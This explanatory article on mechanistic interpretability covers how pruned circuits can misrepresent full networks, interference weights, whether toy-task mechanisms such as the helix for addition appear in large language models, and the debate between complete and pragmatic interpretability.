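Even the circuits for sensible tasks differed from the original network. In the full network, one attention head finds the name and copies information from it, but in a pruned circuit for pronouns, the same head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the remaining channels are active only on names, so the other tokens add almost nothing. Anyone who studied only the circuit would miss how the full network finds the name.

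Some nodes also changed roles. One node was active on questions in the pruned circuit, but in the full network its activity at the end of a sentence didn't show whether the sentence was a question. Another node tracked the gender of the first name in a pruned circuit but not in the full network.

Drori's last experiment is the clearest, because it shows the circuit and the network giving different answers. The task is to finish sentences with "him" or "her", and two rules fit all the examples he used for pruning:

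| Prompt | Match the first name | Reverse the second name |
|---|---|---|
| "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" | him | him |
| "when leo went to the shop, alex urged" | him | her |

All the pruning examples had one male and one female name, like the first row. On prompts with two names of the same gender, the full network gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Drori pruned it 100 times from different random starts and kept the 77 circuits that reached a loss below 0.15. Many of them gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the names had the same gender, which means they used the second rule.

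Adding prompts like the one in the second row to the pruning examples would expose this error. But Drori could choose the right prompts only because he had thought of both rules. With a less familiar task, a researcher may not know the alternative rule.

### How deletion can create a signal

A commenter on Drori's post who works on parameter decomposition, a way of splitting a network's weights into simpler components, offered an explanation. Deleting a node can introduce an effect that was absent from the full network, as well as remove information. If one node adds 3 to a word's score and another subtracts 3, the two cancel out, and deleting the second raises the score by 3. With thousands of nodes to choose from, pruning can find many such pairs and keep whichever node is useful.

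Drori found another way for a circuit to gain strength. Before computing the scores, his networks rescale the list of numbers at each position to a standard size. Suppose the list has size 10 and 50 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer. Their total of 5 becomes 0.5 after the network divides by 10. If pruning keeps only five of these nodes and deletes so much else that the size of the list falls to 1, the five nodes add 0.5 and the network divides by 1. The result is again 0.5, so a tenth of the nodes appear to produce the full effect.

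When Drori fixed the rescaling at its values in the full network, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Fixing the rescaling made the pronoun circuits generalise better in a larger network but worse in a smaller one, so it is only a partial remedy. The fit at the end of Gao and colleagues' procedure may allow something similar, since it can also amplify a weak signal.

The commenter's remedy is to choose the nodes to keep, then let an adversary delete or restore each of the others to make the loss as high as possible. A circuit that depends on one half of a cancellation fails when the adversary restores the other half. The adversary must make the same choice for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it could exploit random noise on single inputs and break even a faithful circuit.

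It is less clear how far Drori's results apply to OpenAI's circuits. He replaced deleted nodes with zeros because this usually gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues used averages. He later wrote that averages might have given more faithful circuits, although the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would then have needed about 100 nodes. Another commenter was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, having usually found the opposite, but called the evidence that nodes and attention patterns change "very crisp".

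Drori also says that his results count against the pruning method, not against training with sparse weights. The string and bracket circuits have more evidence behind them than a low loss, especially the bracket circuit, which correctly predicted the full network's mistakes. The circuits that Gao and colleagues pruned automatically and didn't study by hand have much less evidence behind them.

Similar problems can arise without pruning. *Cross-layer transcoders* are networks trained to imitate a model's layers using simpler features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a toy network whose true circuit is known, which provides a right answer to check them against. The transcoders can replace a calculation with several steps with a sum of one-step calculations that gives the same behaviour.

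### Two circuits in one network

Sometimes two different circuits really are present in the same network. For XOR, Méloux and colleagues found 85 sub-networks of one small network that all gave the right answers. A network that combines the two hand-built XOR designs shows how this can happen, and which tests can tell the circuits apart:

y = 0.7 × [ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)] + 0.3 × [ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)]

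The first bracket is the counting design and the second is the difference design. Treat any output above 0.5 as a 1. To extract either pair of neurons, replace the other pair with its average over the four inputs:

| x₁, x₂ | Full network | Counting pair kept | Difference pair kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

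Each circuit gets every answer right with two neurons. The counting pair has a lower loss, but a loss target that both pairs meet would not distinguish them. If one pair is deleted from the full network, the other still gives the right answers, so deletion doesn't distinguish them either and makes each pair appear unnecessary.

Swapping values between inputs does separate the two circuits. On (1,1), the network's answer is 0. If the counting pair is given the values it has on (0,1), the output becomes 0.7 and the answer changes to 1. If the difference pair is given its values from (0,1) instead, the output is only 0.3 and the answer stays 0. When the two pairs favour different answers, the counting pair therefore determines the result. Replacing the counting pair with its average hid this because the average favours neither answer, so the difference pair determined the result.

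The adversary from the comments on Drori's post leads to the same conclusion. If a researcher claims that the difference pair is the circuit, the adversary can replace only the second counting neuron with its average, which raises the output on (1,1) to 1.05, a wrong answer. If the researcher claims instead that the counting pair is the circuit, the adversary can't produce a wrong answer by deleting any combination of the difference neurons.

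If the two pairs contributed equally, either swap would give exactly 0.5 and neither pair would decide the answer. An accurate description would have to include both, but pruning for the smallest circuit would still discard one. A minimal circuit can therefore leave out half of what a network does, even when the description of the other half is correct.

### Weights that do nothing useful

Every weight in the combined XOR network belongs to one of the two designs. In a trained language model, many connections may not belong to any useful circuit. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured how common such connections are in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. (Turner and Wu had also mentored Drori's project.)

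The first step was to calculate virtual weights, each of which is the total direct effect of one understandable part of the network on another, such as the effect of an input token on the score of an output token. The direct path from 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions to 4,096 output scores has about 21 million virtual weights. The network stores only about 2.1 million learned numbers for this path, so training can't set each virtual weight separately, and improving one can change many others.

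Turner and colleagues define interference weights as virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the network's behaviour. They look for them with two measurements. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when they remove the weight, so it is negative if the weight does harm. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the network's predictions, whether for better or worse. They estimate it as

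½ × the average of Varₚ(a),

where a lists the weight's contributions to the output scores and Varₚ is their variance under the network's predicted probabilities p.

A large weight on an unlikely token's score has almost no effect. For example, suppose a weight adds 2 to the score of a single token. If that token has a probability of 50%, the weight's effectiveness on this input is ½ × 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the probability is 0.01%, the effectiveness is about 0.0002.

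The network can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", whose last two tokens are "IN" and "E". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, the prediction gets worse. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped far down the list and "E" rose to second place, behind "T".

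The vast majority of the most effective weights in the network are helpful, while moderately effective weights are a mix of helpful and harmful ones. A weight's size is a poor guide to how effective or helpful it is. Some features have large weights that make sense, such as one that responds to Chinese text and predicts parts of Chinese characters, but others have large weights that do nothing useful.

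### What counts towards a circuit's size

The number of weights in this one network depends enormously on how people count them:

| What counts | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Stored parameters | 2.9 million |
| All virtual weights | 331 million |
| The most effective 30%, which raises the loss by 0.01 | 99 million |
| The most effective 15%, which raises the loss by 0.07 | 50 million |
| The most helpful weights, up to 90% of the total helpfulness | 8 million |

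The last row is an estimate from a random sample of 7,765 weights. It adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, but removing many together could have a different effect. In the same sample, 47.6% of the weights had positive average helpfulness, although many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Removing only the interference would therefore still leave tens of millions of weights to understand, even in a one-layer network.

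These results also bear on the 16-fold difference that Gao and colleagues found. They pruned nodes, not edges, and counted every nonzero weight between the remaining nodes. In a dense network, ten channels that feed ten neurons have 100 edges, whether or not all 100 matter. If 70% of the edges in the dense circuits were useless and none in the sparse ones were, removing them would reduce the difference to about fivefold. But useless edges can't explain the whole difference, because Drori counted nodes and still usually found smaller circuits in sparse networks.

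Sparse weights largely avoid this problem. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a note on the OpenAI work, presents the absence of interference weights as the method's main advantage, though this comes at "a terrible cost" in training.

Turner and colleagues suspect that better ways of ranking weights won't make their network much simpler. They think it needs a different description, perhaps one that groups tokens by language or part of speech instead of treating each separately. Similarly, the weights for modular multiplication looked dense under one transform and sparse under another. The size of a circuit cut from a trained network therefore depends on both the parts people use to describe it and the connections they remove.

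## What a toy task can show about a large language model

Researchers study how small networks do toy tasks, such as adding two numbers mod 113, because they hope to find the same mechanisms in large language models, which are much harder to analyze. They reason that if a small network learns a certain mechanism for a task, a language model that can do the same task probably uses that mechanism too.

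The toy network, though, was trained on only one task, with clean symbols as inputs, and the researchers chose that task because they knew an exact solution. A language model is trained to predict all kinds of text. Sums make up a tiny share of that text, and the weights that help with them also serve many other purposes. An unreliable method may be good enough for such a model, so it may not contain a short, exact algorithm. Even among toy networks for modular addition, small changes in width or attention were enough to switch the learned algorithm from the Clock to the Pizza.

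A result from a toy task is only a hypothesis about a language model, but it is useful because it shows researchers what to look for.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the Clock in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, language models with six to eight billion parameters each. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, each of which the models read as a single token. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

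Inside the models, each number's position combines a straight line with four circles. The line tracks the number's size. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so a number returns to the same point on the period-10 circle each time it grows by 10. A line and a circle together make a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a helix. These periods reflect the way people write numbers, whereas the five frequencies used by the transformer trained on addition mod 113 had no obvious meaning.

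Adding angles on these circles can produce an ordinary sum. Suppose a model computed 47 + 38 and scored each candidate by the Clock's rule, with equal weight on all four circles:

| Candidate | Period 100 | Period 10 | Period 5 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **85** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | **4.00** |
| 86 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −1.00 | 1.12 |
| 95 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.81 |
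| 185 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

The circles easily separate 85 from 86 but barely separate 85 from 95. They can't separate 85 from 185 at all, so the model needs the line to do that.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced the internal state at that number with the one the helix formula gives for the right number, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. At the best layer, it rose by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they used the model's true state for the right number and 3.1 when they used a polynomial formula with the same number of terms.

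This is a substitution test inside a model with billions of parameters, but the replacement is only partly hand-built. Its formula has nine terms, with 900 coefficients fitted by regression at each layer. The coefficients alone don't explain the success, because a helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position. Layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that into scores for the answer. The researchers suspect that the middle layers combine the two helices using the angle formulas, but they could not isolate how this happens. The Clock and the Pizza differ at this step, so the evidence supports circular representations of the inputs and the answer but doesn't establish which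 method connects them. The researchers also say that the Clock could be one of several methods working together.

### Many unreliable rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. In their main model, Llama3-8B, they found a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96, where 0 is the right answer's score when every component is replaced with an average and 1 is its score in the full model. They measured faithfulness only on problems that the model got right.

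In the later half of the network, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, perform most of the arithmetic. Many of them follow a simple rule. On "226 − 68 =", one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to features such as an even first number. Each rule raises the scores of many answers, and the right one, 158, scores highest because several rules raise its score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics.

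Researchers sorted 91% of the important neurons into rule types that they had defined by looking at examples. Deleting all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems that the rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from a baseline of 95%. Accuracy generally fell less on problems outside the rule, so the rules affect the answers they should affect.

The account is much weaker at predicting mistakes. If the model failed because too few rules covered a problem, the problems it got wrong should have had fewer matching neurons than the ones it got right, but they had more. On average, the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support when the model got a problem wrong, but the difference is too small to predict which problems it will fail.

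The two accounts partly describe the same thing at different levels. A neuron that takes its input from the period-10 circle for the sum responds to particular final digits, so it would look like a rule about the last digit. A neuron that uses the line or the period-100 circle could respond to a range of answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with waves of these periods, and the fitted inputs gave about 75% of the performance of the real ones. The accounts still differ on whether the model first computes the sum as a single quantity and then converts it into an answer, or combines the outputs of many rules without that step.

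### An approximate path and an exact one

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer as roughly 92. The other handles the last digits with what amounts to a lookup table, in which one feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and favours answers ending in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would have given the same answer, so the approximate path doesn't have to be very precise.

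This division fits the helix well. The period-10 circle gives the last digit but not the tens, so the approximate path has to help there. But the evidence comes from a replacement model, in which cross-layer transcoders stand in for part of the network. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, introduced this method. The transcoders can leave out intermediate steps, so the apparent lookup table could be a summary of a longer computation.

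| Part of a toy mechanism | In the language models |
|---|---|
| Numbers on circles | Present in the three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied, with decimal periods and an added line |
| Adding by combining angles | The sum appears on a helix, but nobody has isolated the step that puts it there |
| Separate treatment of digits and carries | Claude 3.5 Haiku handles the last digit separately, but estimates the size instead of passing a carry |
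| One exact method for every input | Not found |

Results from 2026 are mixed on whether large models work like the toy networks. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) reports a rotational structure in the directions that represent digits, which recalls the toy networks. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) fits the bag of heuristics, as its title indicates. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) is the hardest to reconcile with inferring a large model's method from a toy task. It reports that Llama uses base-10 addition for concepts that repeat in a cycle, such as months. The obvious toy version of that task is modular addition, which would suggest a circle with twelve places. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that a unified account of arithmetic in language models is still missing.

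All of this concerns models that read a whole number as one token. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that a model such as Gemma-2-9B, which reads digits separately, must also combine them. The digit-by-digit designs from the addition contests may be a better guide to such models.

### Two attention heads or twenty-six

In indirect object identification, a model has to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is Mary, the name that occurs only once. GPT-2 small gets about 80% of these sentences right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how it does this with a circuit of 26 of its 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Some heads copy a name to the output, and others suppress the repeated name. They tested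 whether the circuit works like the model, whether it leaves anything out, and whether it contains anything unnecessary. The results supported the explanation but also showed gaps in it.

A far smaller network can solve a symbolic version of the task. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) used six names and sequences with names in three fixed places, such as John, Mary, Mary. The network has to give the name that isn't repeated. Training used all 60 possible sequences, and a transformer with one layer, two attention heads and no hidden neurons got every one right. With a single head and the same number of parameters, it could only narrow the answer to the two names present.

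One head fails if it treats all names alike. The head has to raise the scores of the names it reads, or absent names would win. For John, Mary, Mary, it must then give the first position more attention than the other two combined. It can't do that and also give the second position more attention than the other two combined, as John, Mary, John requires.

Two heads can solve the task with a design simple enough to write down. One head reads the first two names and adds them. The other reads the third name and subtracts it. For John, Mary, Mary, the scores are:

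| Name | First head | Second head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **John** | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| Mary | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Any other name | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trained network's first head also adds the two names, but its second head's output is closest to the right name minus the wrong one, so it raises John as well as lowering Mary. When Adhikari gave all the names the same embedding, the second head attended mainly to the third place, as in the hand-written design.

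Adhikari also reports that the second head attends to whichever of the first two names isn't repeated. A one-layer network can't do this for every input. In a single layer, the score a head gives to a name depends only on that name and its position, so if the first two names are John and Mary, the ratio of attention between them is the same whether the third name is John or Mary.

The pattern appears in averages over many inputs, and a head can produce it just by giving some names more attention than others. Suppose the head gives John nine times as much weight as Mary at every position. For John, Mary, Mary, the unrepeated name gets 82% of the attention. For Mary, John, John, it gets 5%, and the two copies of John split the rest. On average, the unrepeated name gets 44% and the first copy of the repeated one gets 28%, although the head never checks for repetition. This problem is easy to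 miss in the verbal description but becomes obvious as soon as one tries to write down the weights.

Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be much bigger than those in small networks because large models learn many tasks at once. Comparing GPT-2 with the small network can't establish this, because their tasks differ too. GPT-2 has to find the names in ordinary sentences, where they can appear anywhere. The small network relies on fixed positions, and when Adhikari trained it without positional information, its accuracy was only about 70%. Some of GPT-2's 26 heads may do work that the symbolic task doesn't require. Training a small network on the natural sentences alone, or adding other tasks to the symbolic one, would separate these explanations.

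The mechanism also depends on the network's depth, even for the same 60 sequences. A network with two layers and one head in each learned to pass information from the first layer to the second. Accuracy collapsed when the first layer's output was removed from the input that determines the second layer's attention pattern. GPT-2's circuit also works in several steps, so the one-layer solution may be a poor guide to any deeper model.

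### Networks with an answer key

Researchers also use hand-built networks to test interpretability tools, a use that doesn't depend on large models working like small ones. Whoever set the weights knows the mechanism, so researchers can run a tool on the network and compare the circuit it finds with the real one.

Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, makes such networks automatically by turning a short program into the weights of a transformer. For example, if the program reports what share of the items so far are the letter x, Tracr would use one part of the network to mark each x and an attention head to average the marks. A tool for analyzing networks should find those parts and no others.

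In compiled networks, each quantity has its own place and most weights are zero, so a tool could do well on them and still fail on a trained network where features overlap. InterpBench, a 2024 collection by Rohan Gupta and colleagues, is meant to address this problem. Its networks get their weights from gradient descent, but the training also requires chosen parts to carry out the steps of a known program. If a researcher swaps the value of one of those parts, the output must change as the program predicts, and parts outside the circuit must have no effect.

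If a tool fails on a hand-built network, the tool is at fault, because the network has a known mechanism to find. Success is weaker evidence that the tool will work on a large language model, because the builders chose the mechanism and those that arise in training may look different. Knowing the mechanism can still expose real mistakes, such as accepting either half of the combined XOR network as the full explanation because that half works alone.

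Published circuits in language models are less reliable answer keys than hand-built ones. For the way GPT-2 small decides that one number is greater than another, Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* found differences from an earlier published circuit, and nobody knows the true mechanism. AI systems that do interpretability research can also recall a published circuit instead of discovering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 recites the known circuit for indirect object identification, down to particular head numbers, and credits it to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues, who published it, worked mostly at Redwood Research. A newly compiled network avoids this problem because a model can't have read about it.

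A toy network can also become part of a larger one. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, worked out how a small network adds six-digit numbers, copied its weights into a larger network, and then trained the larger network mainly on subtraction. The larger network reused the copied circuit for both addition and subtraction. The toy mechanism is relevant to the larger network because it was deliberately copied there, but further training can change the copied weights, so researchers have to check them again.

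### Splitting up a language model's weights

Parameter decomposition was tested on toy networks with known answers before it was applied to a language model, for which no answer is known. The method splits each weight matrix into simple pieces that add up to the original. Each piece measures how strongly its input matches one pattern and outputs another pattern in proportion. A second network predicts which pieces matter for each token. Removing any combination of the other pieces, wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged.

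Earlier versions of the method recovered known mechanisms in toy networks, including mechanisms in superposition. In May 2026, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire and elsewhere applied a new version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They made the test stricter by letting an adversary choose how much of each supposedly unimportant piece to remove, the remedy that a commenter had proposed for Drori's misleading circuits.

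The decomposition uses about 10,000 pieces, of which about 205 matter for a typical token. With only those pieces active, the loss rises from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model reached losses in that range after 8% to 12% of its training computation, so the pieces capture much of its behaviour but miss a good deal of what it learned later.

The sentence "The princess lost her crown" shows why the adversary matters. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the pieces that predict "her", once with the adversary and once without:

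| Pieces kept | Probability of "her" |
|---|---|
| Full model | 58.6% |
| 6 pieces, all others removed | 89.5% |
| 6 pieces, adversary controls the others | Under 0.05% |
| 150 pieces, all others removed | About 100% |
| 150 pieces, adversary controls the others | 44.3% |

The six pieces are easy to interpret. Some carry the femaleness of "princess" forward, and others encode that "lost" often comes before a pronoun. They still work when "lady" replaces "princess". But they give "her" a higher probability than the full model does, because they leave out the pieces that make other words more likely. A researcher who saw only the small circuit could easily mistake it for a complete explanation.

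The researchers no longer had a known mechanism to compare the pieces with in the language model, but they could test the pieces in other ways. When they allowed up to four times as many pieces, the number in use stayed about the same, so the method was not simply splitting pieces to use up the larger allowance. Deleting particular pieces also had the expected effects. For example, removing one from the original model changed its top prediction from "her" to "his".

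They also edited the model by hand. One piece responded to the start of an emoticon, such as a colon, and they rewrote its output so that the model finished emoticons as surprised faces. For comparison, they trained a small addition to the same weights. With ten examples, the trained edit disturbed nearby text less than the manual one did, but other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The researchers call their example cherry-picked, but it is still a direct, if modest, test of understanding, because they predicted what a weight change would do before making it.

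Other doubts are harder to settle. The decomposition withstands about 20 steps of the adversary's search but fails badly after 160. Complete resistance may not be the right target, since an adversary can combine harmless noise into a large effect. The circuits for "her" also can't be used to build a network, because they show how strongly pieces influence each other, but computing the output still requires the original model. Bushnaq and colleagues add that calling the pieces true mechanisms assumes that a language model has true mechanisms.

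### Complete or useful understanding

These results bear on a dispute over whether interpretability should aim to explain networks completely (the ambitious view) or to find partial explanations that help with particular problems (the pragmatic view).

ARC released AlgZoo during this debate as a challenge to the ambitious side, which includes ARC itself. Language models can easily find the second-largest of ten numbers, so a complete explanation of a language model would have to cover that ability. Researchers can't yet explain a 432-parameter network that does only this task. They can inspect every weight and run the network as often as they like, so they lack a method rather than computing power or access. Studying a model with billions more parameters seems unlikely to give them one.

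Partial explanations also leave gaps of unknown importance. The faithfulness of 0.96 in Llama3-8B is an average over correct answers, so it gives little information about rare cases. If a model does something dangerous once in a million prompts, a test of 10,000 prompts will miss it 99% of the time. An explanation that covers only typical behaviour could miss it too. One of ARC's main aims is to estimate the probability of such rare events.

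The pragmatic case for partial findings is that they can answer specific questions about large models, which people already use and can't wait for a complete theory of. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the 1, as taught in school, but its internal features point to a different method. We can tell from this, without explaining its other features, that a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong. Similarly, the study of weight-sparse transformers used an incomplete account of bracket counting to correctly predict mistakes in ordinary models.

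Pragmatists can also question how much AlgZoo shows about large models. The 432-parameter network reuses the same few neurons at every step, while a large model may have room to keep some mechanisms separate. ARC also requires an explanation to match random sampling, which is a demanding standard for so small a network. But the pragmatic approach needs a demanding standard too, which is that a partial explanation should do better than simpler tools at the job in question. The emoticon edit fell short of this standard once there were enough examples for ordinary training to do better.

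The two sides disagree less than their labels suggest. ARC says that partial success at estimating rare events could bring practical benefits. It describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability", since it may yield a number without an explanation that people can follow. Much of the remaining disagreement depends on what someone wants to show. A partial explanation may be enough to find one harmful mechanism in a model, but ruling out every such mechanism requires an account of everything the model could do.
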